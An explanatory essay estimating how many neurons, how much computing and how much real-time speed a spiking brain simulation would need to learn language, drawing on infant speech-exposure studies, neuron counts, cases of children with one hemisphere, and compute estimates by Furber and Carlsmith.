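# How Large a Real-Time Brain Simulation Must Be to Learn Language

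## What the question asks, and why speed matters

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, the activity of a network of model nerve cells, or neurons. Neuroscientists mostly build such programs to study the brain, for example to see how a seizure spreads. Some researchers think a simulated brain could also learn a language roughly as a child does, by listening to speech in a world it can see and act in, if it had enough neurons and ran as fast as a living brain. By their account, today's real-time simulations are too small by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This claim is partly about computers, but it also depends on what counts as a neuron, as fast, and as having learned a language.

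### Neurons, synapses and simulated time

Most of these simulations use spiking neuron models, in which a cell adds up its inputs over time and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Spikes reach other cells through connections called synapses, each of which has a strength. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models at the University of Waterloo, described the arithmetic in an interview with the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (*A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith*, 2019). The program multiplies each arriving spike by the strength of the synapse, smooths the result over time with a filter, and adds it to the receiving cell's input. The program also updates the voltage of each cell body, but synapses take three or four orders of magnitude more computing in total because there are so many more of them. Researchers therefore usually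 measure the computing a simulation needs in synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse.

A network with fixed synapses can respond to speech, but learning from it requires plasticity, a rule by which synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity. Wang and Aimone (2024) point out in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that spikes play out over milliseconds, plasticity over seconds, and some rewiring over months. A simulation therefore has to take steps short enough to capture spikes and run long enough for learning to happen. With steps of one millisecond, which Eliasmith typically uses, three years of experience take about 95 billion steps, each of which updates the whole network.

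How long that takes depends on the slowdown factor:

$$\text{slowdown factor} = \frac{T_{\text{wall}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the elapsed clock time and $T_{\text{model}}$ is the amount of brain time simulated. A factor of 1 is real time. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ratio and says that robots need a factor of 1, while researchers studying learning and development, which take hours and days of brain time, would like it well below 1. The paper's own network of about 80,000 neurons reached a factor of roughly 0.6, but its synapses did not learn in those runs, though in principle they could have.

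### Four things that "learning language" can mean

The least demanding sense of learning language is linking words to things, but even that is harder than it looks. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* starts from the philosopher Quine's example of a speaker who points at a rabbit in a field and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour. The learner also has to separate the word from continuous speech, and many words don't name objects.

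Learning a language also means learning word order, which in English shows who did what to whom. *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) sets out a programme for building machines that learn language as infants do. Its simple test of word order is whether a machine can tell that "the dog eats the cat" is a sentence and "the eats dog the cat", which contains the same words, is not. Other languages show who did what to whom with small grammatical elements instead of position, so a network that has learned English word order has solved one version of the problem.

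A full grammar lets a speaker produce and understand a practically unlimited number of sentences, and children have to learn it from the limited number they hear. A network that handles a dozen sentence patterns may have learned word order and still be far from a full grammar.

In conversation, the learner also has to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal sentence, and reply on time. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the typical gap between two speakers' turns at about 200 milliseconds, while preparing an utterance takes over 600. People must therefore be composing their reply while the other person is still talking. *Human turn-taking development* reports a newer, shorter average gap of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages.

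Dupoux stresses that children learn on all of these levels more or less at once, though experimenters have managed to test them at quite different ages: matching words to pictures at 11 months, judging whether a sentence is true at three years, and judging whether people would use a sentence to mean a certain thing at five. For the last ability, he put a question mark in place of an equivalent machine test. He also noticed that the models of his day that started from real sound got as far as speech sounds and word forms. The models that learned grammar and meaning worked from text, with the words already separated, so a simulation that learns from text skips a large part of what an infant does.

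Estimates of the simulation size needed for language often don't specify the level of language ability. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) mentions natural language among the things brains can do, then counts the whole brain, with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and about 10<sup>4</sup> inputs to each. That is a fair estimate for a complete brain, but we can't infer from it how large a simulation must be to learn fifty nouns, or whether holding a conversation requires the whole brain.

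### A childhood at a slowdown of 30

In November 2025, a group led from the Allen Institute in Seattle and a university in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. At roughly 30 times slower than real time, simulating the first three years of a child's life would take about 90 years. Spaun, a model of 2.5 million neurons that Eliasmith's laboratory built to perform several small tasks, originally needed 2.5 hours for each simulated second, according to Mundy's *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*. At that speed, 9,000 times slower than real time, the same three years would take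 27,000 years.

Even real time is slow for research. If each trial of a learning rule takes three years, a laboratory with one machine can finish only three trials in a decade, and first attempts rarely work. Wang and Aimone therefore want brain simulations to run much faster than real time.

People also can't hold a conversation with a slow simulation. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a typical turn in conversation lasts about two seconds. At a slowdown of 30, an adult would have to make that turn last a minute, and the 200-millisecond pause before the reply would last six seconds. At a slowdown of 9,000, the turn would take five hours and the pause half an hour.

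How much this matters depends on whether children need interaction or only need to hear speech. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, described in *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*. Infants from English-speaking homes had 12 sessions of Mandarin between nine and ten months of age. Those who met the speakers in person could afterwards tell apart Mandarin speech sounds that infants of that age normally stop distinguishing, but those who had the same sessions on video or as sound alone could not. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes an older case in which deaf parents tried to teach their hearing children spoken English through television, without success. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* identifies responsiveness as the missing ingredient, since a recorded face almost never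 adapts to where the infant is looking, or to the infant's smiles and babbling.

This is good evidence that live company helps infants learn speech sounds, but weaker evidence about why. According to the review *Do the Eyes Have It?*, infants may be more alert with a person in the room, or the person may give more cues, such as eye gaze, to what the words are about. If alertness is the only reason, a simulation could do without a partner, since its builders can set its attention as they like. Dupoux adds that in some cultures adults address very little speech to infants, who still learn to talk. He suspects that a fair amount of early learning can happen without feedback from adults.

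Researchers can also avoid the problem by simulating the surroundings and running them as slowly as the brain. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) describes software that connects a simulated network to a simulated robot. It treats real time as important for controlling robots but much less so for questions in computational neuroscience, where the benefit is rich sensory input from an environment that the researcher can easily configure. For language, the surroundings would have to include a parent. Dupoux sketched a setup in which the child's side has a learner and a component that produces speech, and the adult's side has a component that monitors the child and another that replies. He thought most of the ingredients existed separately and, cautiously, that they could be combined. A simulated parent could run 30 times slower than real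 time to match the brain, but the simulation would still take 90 years.

### What an infant hears: Dupoux's roadmap

Dupoux's programme starts from the child's experience and sets no requirement about neurons. He asks that a model handle realistic amounts of data, that its input be as close as possible to what infants' senses receive, ideally from long recordings made in homes, and that researchers give machines and people the same tests. If the results overlap numerically, he calls machine and human "cognitively indistinguishable" on those tests.

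He drew on four studies of families to determine how much speech a model may have, converting the studies' various measures into hours and words per year.

| Group in Dupoux's estimates | All speech heard, per year | Speech addressed to the child, per year |
|---|---|---|
| English, urban, high status (13 families) | 1,221 h; 11.0M words | 786 h; 7.1M words |
| English, urban, high status (6 families) | 2,023 h; 18.2M words | 1,223 h; 11.0M words |
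| Dutch, urban, high status (1 child) | 931 h; 9.3M words | 140 h; 1.4M words |
| English, urban, low status (6 families) | 363 h; 3.3M words | 225 h; 2.0M words |
| Spanish, urban, low status (29 families) | 363 h; 3.3M words | 225 h; 2.0M words |
| Mayan, rural, low status (6 families) | 503 h; 4.5M words | 234 h; 2.1M words |

For most of the studies, the conversions use nine waking hours a day and 400 milliseconds a word, and Dupoux himself advises treating the results with great caution. Families within a group also differ widely. Among the Spanish-speaking families, the yearly total ranged from 52 to 1,049 hours. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, the amount of speech addressed to children may be only a third of the Mayan figure. Dupoux estimates that over four years adults address between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech to a child, or 8 to 44 million words. (The word counts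 agree with the table, but the hours are somewhat low, since four times the yearly figures would be about 940 to 4,900.) For comparison, Deep Speech 2, a leading speech recogniser of the time, was trained on more than 10,000 hours of transcribed speech.

The amount of speech children hear seems to have little effect on when they begin to babble. It can vary tenfold, yet they start between about six and ten months. Something other than a large supply of speech must make children such efficient learners. The candidates are the size of the brain, its built-in structure and the quality of its learning rule. People who hope bigger simulations will learn language are betting on brain size.

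The figures also give a shorter estimate if the simulation needs only the hours in which somebody speaks to it. At a slowdown of 30, those 700 to 4,000 hours would take between two and a half and fourteen years, which a determined laboratory could consider. At a slowdown of 9,000, they would take roughly 700 to 4,100 years. This estimate assumes that a child learns nothing useful for language while looking at things, handling them, overhearing adults or sleeping, and that is unlikely to be entirely true.

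Dupoux writes that the computing power of a human brain is "currently unknown". The supercomputers of his day could simulate only a fraction of a brain at the level of synapses, and several orders of magnitude more slowly than real time. If that is a guide, he writes, every model of 2016 was "massively underpowered compared to a child's brain". This comes close to the claim about size, but he uses it as a reason not to require that models be biologically plausible. Without knowing how much computation the brain can do, nobody can reject a learning method for needing too much. His other reason is that a method that seems to need too much computation may have a variant that needs little. For example, Gibbs sampling, a statistical procedure that some models use to find word boundaries, needs an infinite number of steps in theory, but a version that stops early works reasonably well.

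The second reason is in some tension with the remark about underpowered models. If one program can do the same job as another with less compute, then the compute needed to imitate a brain synapse by synapse is what one particular method requires, not the minimum for learning what the brain learns.

Dupoux does keep one biological limit: the learner's starting state has to fit into the genome. A recogniser for the speech sounds of one language took about 400 megabytes, and the part of the genome that separates humans from apes holds about 40 megabytes, so the genome cannot contain finished systems for all 6,000 or more languages.

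### Number, speed and detail

The compute gap is the computing power a language-learning simulation would need, divided by what existing real-time simulations achieve. It depends on how many neurons the simulation contains, how fast it runs, and how much of the biology of each cell and synapse it includes, especially plasticity.

Each part can change independently of the others. Mundy worked out how to fit Spaun onto SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine (a computer built to run spiking neurons, with memory and processing close together). He tested his methods on a core component of the model and concluded that the whole model could run in real time, a 9,000-fold speedup with no added neurons. The mouse cortex simulation takes a lot of computation because of its detail. Its builders represent each neuron as a branching tree of compartments, while Kurth and colleagues use a single point. If an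 undated news item, *fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, is correct, the mouse model lacks plasticity, so it would learn nothing in its 90 years.

The parts also compete for the same computing power. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* lists plasticity, large networks and many-compartment neurons as features that make a simulation run slower than real time. Adding processors helps only up to a point, because they have to spend time communicating with each other.

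The gap between existing simulations and a human brain of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons depends on which simulation is used for comparison and whether speed is counted. The mouse cortex simulation is four orders of magnitude short in neurons alone. Including its slowdown makes the gap between five and six orders of magnitude, on the generous assumption that computation grows in proportion to size. The network of Kurth and colleagues, which runs in real time, is six orders of magnitude short. A simulation by Lu and colleagues that Wang and Aimone discuss has already closed the gap in neurons, with 86 billion simplified ones, but has only about a tenth of the brain's synapses.

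None of these figures includes the extra computation that more detailed neurons would require, and this is the greatest uncertainty. Furber conceded that we do not know which parts of a neuron's behaviour matter for its computing and which merely keep it alive. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites, the branches on which a cell receives its inputs, would greatly increase the computation needed for the same number of neurons. However, language may not need the whole brain, which would reduce the total. A forecast that the gap will close in ten to fifteen years depends on assumptions about both the detail and how much of the brain is needed, usually without stating them. Eliasmith is more explicit in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*. His timeline of 2015 measures size by the number of neurons and assumes a system that interacts with the real world in real time.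 He adds the caveat that real neurons are more sophisticated computationally than the ones people usually simulate.

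## Evidence from anatomy: how many neurons language needs

Estimates of how large a simulation must be usually start from the number of neurons in the whole brain (about 86 billion), in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer (about 16 billion), or in the areas of cortex that neurologists have long tied to language (roughly 1 billion). The first two counts come from dissected brains, while the third comes from a short calculation with much less certain assumptions.

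### The whole brain and the cortex

Researchers estimated the 86 billion figure from samples, using a method called the isotropic fractionator. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers grind a piece of brain in detergent until it becomes a suspension of loose cell nuclei, dye the nuclei so that they glow, and count those in a tiny measured volume under a microscope. They scale this count up to the full volume of the suspension to get the total for the piece. A second dye attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. Multiplying the total by that fraction gives the number of neurons in the piece, and adding up the pieces gives the number in the whole brain.

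Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the human figure rests on four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. They had 86.1 billion neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is wide:

$$86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 99 \text{ billion}$$

The factor 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. The only other count Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. It gave an average of 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion, and he could not explain the difference. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling for weight would raise their average to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not contain more neurons. The difference hardly matters for the size of a simulation, because the two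 intervals together span 61 to 99 billion, which is less than a factor of two.

About 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that scientists long associated mainly with movement. Nearly all of these are granule cells, which receive only about five inputs each. The cerebellum also has some 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 inputs each, which brings its total to two trillion synapses at most. A cortical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the cortex has 16 to 160 trillion. Four fifths of the brain's neurons therefore hold a tenth of its synapses or less. Since synapses account for most of the computing, simulating a whole brain should take little more computing than simulating a cortex, provided that cells in the two structures fire at similar rates. Furber's figures for the whole brain come to 10<sup>15</sup>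 synapses, about six times the upper estimate here.

Synapse totals are also rough because they depend on how synapses per neuron are counted. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron, then halves the result because every synapse joins two cells. Halving is correct if the count per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but if it includes only incoming ones, the total is half what it should be.

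The cortex count is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total, but also lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others, and across all three, counts ranged from 7 to 32 billion. Some of that spread must be measurement error, and part of it comes from different methods, since some of the researchers used stereology, which counts cells at sampled points in thin slices of tissue. However, stereology and the fractionator can agree quite well. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports slice counts from four Danish brains and finds the fractionator's totals outside the cerebellum within the normal range. If even half the spread is real, some people presumably talk normally with far fewer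 than 16 billion cortical neurons.

### From fifty areas to a billion neurons

The smallest target comes from an informal estimate of 2022, whose purpose was to compare the brain with artificial language models. It starts from the 16 billion neurons of the cortex. It then assumes that language depends mainly on two places: Broca's area in the frontal lobe, where damage classically disturbs speech production, and Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe, where damage disturbs comprehension. Together they make up three of the roughly 50 areas into which the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex, or about 6%:

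$$\frac{3}{50} \times 16 \text{ billion} \approx 0.96 \text{ billion neurons}$$

With 1,000 synapses per neuron, 1 billion neurons have about a trillion synapses. The estimate is 400 to 700 million neurons, with no explanation of why this is lower than its inputs imply. The reason may be that Broca's and Wernicke's areas are in the left hemisphere in most people, while the figure of 16 billion neurons covers both hemispheres. Counting only the left side gives 480 million, so a target of 1 billion also includes the matching areas on the right.

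Taking three areas out of 50 as 6% of the neurons wrongly assumes that all areas are the same size. The same estimate gives vision about 30% of the cortex, but the method used for language would give it only 6%, because the classical visual cortex is also three Brodmann areas (17, 18 and 19). Part of the difference is because vision extends well beyond those three areas, and the same may be true of language. Neurons are also unevenly packed. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports a count across 18 areas in four mice that found zones that differ in how neuron number relates to volume. Even an exact share of the cortex's volume would therefore give only an approximate share of its neurons.

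Brain imaging gives a better idea of where language is processed. In *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022) scanned people as they read sentences and strings of made-up words, and looked for regions that responded more to the sentences. In most people, this method finds three such regions in the left frontal lobe and two in the left temporal lobe. The regions vary from person to person and match anatomical landmarks poorly, so a tally of Brodmann areas is a weak guide to their size. If the network took up two or three times the assumed 6%, the target would be 2 or 3 billion neurons.

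Language also uses regions outside the cortex. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) identifies five regions on the right side of the cerebellum that respond to language. One of them responds strongly to sentences and not at all to a demanding test of spatial memory. The paper also cites evidence that damage to the cerebellum does more lasting harm to language when it happens early in life, whereas early damage to the cortex does less. A child learning to talk may therefore need the cerebellum more than an adult does. If language also used 6% of the cerebellum, that would add about 4 billion neurons, four times the cortical figure, but would increase the number of synapses by only about a tenth. The 6% is only an illustration, because a function's share of the cerebellum doesn't always match its share of the cortex.

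The weakest assumption is that language areas could learn language by themselves. In an adult, they receive words that the auditory system has already picked out of a stream of sound, and they draw on memory and knowledge of the world. They may also need the right input to become language areas. Tuckute and colleagues studied a woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke around the time of birth. Her left frontal lobe was intact, but it showed no response to language in two sets of scans three years apart. It did respond to arithmetic, so the tissue was working. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that the frontal language areas can't form without the temporal ones. This is a single case, but it suggests that a simulation of Broca's area alone would probably not learn grammar.

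Including hearing and vision raises the number of neurons needed. Hearing takes up about 7% of the cortex, according to the 2022 estimate. Language, hearing and vision together would take up 43%, or about 7 billion neurons, not counting memory or control of the mouth. Vision is the largest of the three but isn't strictly necessary, since blind children learn to talk. A simulation that learns from text could do without hearing too.

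### Children who learn language with one hemisphere

Another way to find out how much tissue language needs is to study people who learned it with less. The best-controlled study is *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022). It compared 15 people aged 9 to 26, who had lost part or all of the usual language territory in the left hemisphere to a stroke around birth, with 12 healthy siblings. In a brain scanner, participants judged whether spoken descriptions such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" were correct. The stroke group got 95% right and the siblings 97%, at almost the same speed. On four further language tests, the groups differed significantly only on the easiest, where the stroke group scored 98% and the siblings 99.7%. The stroke group had no extra trouble with passive sentences or sentences with a clause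 embedded in the middle.

Scans showed that 14 of the 15 now processed sentences mainly in the right hemisphere, in regions that mirror the usual ones on the left. The exception had one of the smallest strokes. The same part of the right hemisphere also processed emotion in the voice, as it normally does, in partly separate patches. This supports the idea that language needs a fairly small area, since two functions could share a region that usually holds one. But language also seems to need a particular area, because it didn't spread into whatever healthy cortex was available, even in people who still had plenty of it on the left.

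*Language development and brain reorganization in a child born without the left hemisphere* (Asaridou, Demir-Lira and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme loss in a girl followed from 14 months to 14 years. A blocked artery before birth had left her with no left cerebral hemisphere, though her cerebellum was normal. She was slow to start talking and had speech therapy from age two and a half until fourth grade. By her school years she scored within the normal range on various language tests, and exceptionally well on speech sounds and reading words. She also had highly educated parents and no seizures, and both probably helped. Doctors had described only nine other cases of her condition. Six of those children had had their language assessed, and two of the six showed no delay.

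Other studies find worse outcomes. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* compares 23 people who had strokes around birth with 33 who had none. After adjustment for general intelligence, the stroke group's language scores were 0.8 standard deviations lower. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that recovery from such strokes is often poor and that most patients have lifelong disabilities of some kind. These findings may be compatible with those of Newport and colleagues, who deliberately chose people with few other medical problems and tests that put little load on memory, which is often somewhat weak after an early stroke. They measured what a healthy right hemisphere can do with language, while the less selective studies came closer to measuring what usually happens to patients.

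The health of the remaining tissue also explains much of the variation in language after hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. According to *determinants of functional outcome after pediatric hemispherotomy*, 29 of 35 children with Sturge–Weber syndrome, which usually affects one side of the brain, could speak afterwards, compared with 30 of 69 children whose scans showed abnormalities in both hemispheres. *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* summarises a review of 43 children, which found that the cause of the epilepsy predicted language better than anything else did. Operating earlier did not generally help. In interviews cited by the patient organisation Brain Recovery Project, the parents of 115 children who had lost a hemisphere to surgery described speech as satisfactory in 70% of the children and reading as satisfactory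 in 42% of those over six.

Children described as having "satisfactory speech" can still have gaps in grammar. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarise a Paris study of six children who lost the use of the left hemisphere between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension scores returned to normal within three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* cites what appears to be the same group as an example of complete reorganisation, with a normal verbal IQ in all six. It counts any score above 70 as normal, a threshold that about 98% of people exceed.

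The successes matter more than the average for sizing a simulation, because one child who learns a full grammar with half a cortex shows that the other half isn't essential. Half a cortex is about 8 billion neurons. Nobody counted the girl's cortical neurons, and people vary enough that she could have had anywhere from 4 to 16 billion. She also had a normal cerebellum, with perhaps 70 billion more. Her case doesn't directly test the 1 billion target, because her right hemisphere also handled hearing, vision, memory and movement.

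### Large brains without language

Animals show that a large number of neurons isn't enough for language. *Of mice and men* notes that research has found nothing like human abilities in elephants, whales or dolphins, despite their large brains. The strength of this evidence depends on how many neurons those brains contain, and estimates for whales have changed greatly.

Earlier studies, which counted neurons in slices of tissue, estimated about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, over twice the human average. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half the brain of one minke whale, doubled the result, and found only 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. They suspect that the older studies sampled too little tissue. Their count puts the minke whale in the range of macaques, baboons and elephants, below humans and the great apes. They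 examined only one whale, and the pilot whale is a different species. But if the new method is right, whales have too few cortical neurons to contradict the idea that language appears once a cortex has enough of them.

The same whale had 57.5 billion neurons in total, 54 billion of them in the cerebellum. The lowest human count in Goriely's data is 62 billion, so a minke whale nearly has enough neurons for language if we count the whole brain, which is a good reason to distrust that measure.

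Apes are a better test because a gorilla has around 8 billion cortical neurons, about as many as a human child has in one hemisphere. This figure follows from the estimate by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues that the human cortex has twice as many neurons as the gorilla's or the orangutan's, which have the next most among primates. The girl without a left hemisphere learned English, but no gorilla has fully learned a human language. The comparison isn't exact, since a gorilla's neurons also have to serve two hemispheres and a larger body. Still, 8 billion neurons alone seem unlikely to be enough for a simulation to learn language. It would also need whatever the child has and the gorilla lacks, whether that is the wiring present at birth, a better learning rule or more capable cells.

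### What each target assumes

In the smallest well-documented human example, a person learned language with about 8 billion cortical neurons. Choosing a smaller size means assuming that engineers can replace part of what surrounds the language areas with something that takes less computation. The synapse figures below use 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron.

| Target | Neurons | Synapses | What has to be true |
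|---|---|---|---|
| Classical language areas, both sides | about 1 billion | 1–10 trillion | These areas hold about 6% of cortical neurons and can learn from input that other software prepares |
| One hemisphere of cortex | about 8 billion | 8–80 trillion | The simulation starts with the wiring and learning rules of a healthy human hemisphere, and can do without a cerebellum |
| Whole cortex | about 16 billion | 16–160 trillion | Language draws on most of perception, memory and movement, but not on deeper structures or the cerebellum |
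| Whole brain | about 86 billion (61–99) | 17–162 trillion | Builders can't safely omit any part |

Even the smallest target is about 10,000 times larger than the real-time network of Kurth and colleagues. The last two rows have almost the same number of synapses, so the tenfold uncertainty about synapses per neuron affects the computing required more than the choice between a cortex and a whole brain. How much computing each synapse needs is also unsettled.

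## Evidence from neuron models: the computing needed per second

Most estimates of how much computing a brain simulation needs come from multiplying four numbers:

$$C = N \times S \times r \times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $S$ the number of synapses per neuron, $r$ the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and $k$ the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs for each synaptic event. The product $NSr$ is the number of synaptic events per second, and $C$ is the number of operations per second the computer needs to run in real time. For a given target, $N$ is known fairly well from anatomy, while $S$ and $r$ are each uncertain by about a factor of ten. The largest disagreements are about $k$, because it depends on how much of the biology of synapses and cells the simulation has to include.

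### Furber's calculation of 2004

Furber, a computer engineer at Manchester, used round numbers: 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 10<sup>4</sup> inputs each and 10 computer instructions per synaptic event. He wrote that neurons typically fire at a few tens of spikes per second, but his total of about 10<sup>16</sup> events per second corresponds to ten:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 \times 10 = 10^{17} \text{ instructions per second}$$

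He expected an ordinary processor to reach 10<sup>10</sup> instructions per second within ten years. Ten million of them, at $100 each, would supply the required computing for $1 billion. Storing the strength of every synapse in one byte would have cost another $100 million at 2004 prices, which he expected to fall a thousandfold over 20 years. He also expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second within five years at about $100 million each, but matching his total would have taken a hundred of them, at $10 billion. He concluded that engineers would have to build the neural algorithms directly into hardware, which might cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

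Furber also sketched such a machine, with 100,000 nodes that would each simulate a million neurons and send about one gigabit of spikes per second, a rate he thought quite manageable. He gave each node a gigabyte of memory, but a million neurons with 10,000 synapses each need ten gigabytes at one byte per synapse. He may have been relying on regularities in the brain's wiring, which he thought could reduce the memory needed.

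His calculation is for a very simplified simulation of the biology, in which every neuron and synapse has a counterpart in the machine. He admitted that the processing figure was a guess, and the ten instructions per event are the main reason.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith had a different goal in his report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how much computing would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored with a limited number of digits. He used the brain's biology as evidence of how much computing would match its function. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how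 many are enough for a new one but not whether fewer would do.

He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

| Method | How it works | Results | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the cost of modelling the brain's signals in enough detail to preserve its abilities | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | Plausible; he gives it the most weight |
| Functional | Take a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in earlier work | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
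| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit | At most about 2×10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second | The brain probably needs less than this, but the argument isn't airtight |
| Communication | Estimate how much communication the brain can carry per second, then convert it to FLOP/s at the ratio found in existing computers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in earlier work | He hadn't checked these estimates |

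Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The limit method shows how much the choice of goal matters. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Henry Markram that a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would take about 4×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s. That is about 20 million times the number of irreversible operations per second that the brain's energy supply allows. A computer simulating molecules would use nearly all its computation on physics that contributes nothing to thinking.

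Carlsmith's mechanistic range comes from applying the formula to 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 operations per event. The top of his range equals Furber's total only because two differences cancel out. His highest firing rate is a tenth of Furber's, and his highest number of operations per event is ten times Furber's.

Carlsmith has good reasons for using the lower firing rate. Spikes use a lot of energy, and he cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. At 1.8 per second, by the same calculation, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Laboratory recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes pick up active cells more easily than silent ones. For the average to be ten per second, Lennie's figure would have to be too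 low by one or two orders of magnitude.

One operation per event may be enough because a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which a computer can model with a single addition. Eight bits of precision are probably enough, since measurements suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits. The figure of 100 allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which another researcher estimated takes 40 operations to model, and for whatever else the simple model omits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019) reports that Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, thought 1 to 100 low-precision operations sounded about right, but also said that nobody really knows how much detail a model needs.

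### The cost between spikes

The formula leaves out the computing needed for the neuron itself. A simulation usually updates each cell body at every time step, whether or not the cell fires, and at low firing rates this can take as much computing as all the synapses.

If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and each spike takes one operation, its synapses need 1,000 to 10,000 operations per second. Carlsmith cites 13 operations per millisecond for the Izhikevich model, a fairly simple spiking model that reproduces many firing patterns of real cells. This is 13,000 operations per second for the cell body alone. The older Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million per second. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the two models need about 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

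Eliasmith and Pearlmutter both expect synapses to take most of the computing. They are right if neurons fire often, if each event takes many operations, or if the computer updates every synapse, as well as every cell body, at every step. Otherwise, cell bodies take a significant share, and simulating a whole brain takes more computing than simulating a cortex. With the Izhikevich model, adding the cerebellum's 70 billion neurons would raise the computing needed to update cell bodies about fivefold, from 2×10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Programmers might avoid some of this by letting inputs accumulate over several steps and then calculating which spikes they would have produced, as Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, suggested.

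Updating every synapse at every step would take far more computing. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and a thousand steps per second, the computer would have to make 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, each of which might take several operations. Many simulators instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, but this is harder to do if the synapse also changes between spikes, as it may during learning.

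### Eliasmith's case for simple neurons

Eliasmith expects that simple model neurons like those in Spaun, one of his large models, could reproduce human cognition if there were enough of them, perhaps with somewhat more elaborate dendrites. He aims to match the brain's function and capture some of its biology, and he told Open Philanthropy that he starts with the simplest model and adds detail only when he needs it. His large models have reproduced several kinds of behaviour and some measurements from real brains. He thinks this would be much less likely if brains performed these tasks using mechanisms that his models omit. Simple models have also tended to win contests to predict when a real neuron will fire, because they have fewer parameters and so fit less of the noise.

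This is reasonable evidence for the tasks Eliasmith has tried, but not yet much evidence about language. He says that we are very far from being able to test what a model on the scale of a human brain requires. The contests are also less informative than they look. Carlsmith points out that in many such experiments, researchers inject current straight into the cell body, which doesn't test whether the model captures what the dendrites do to the signal.

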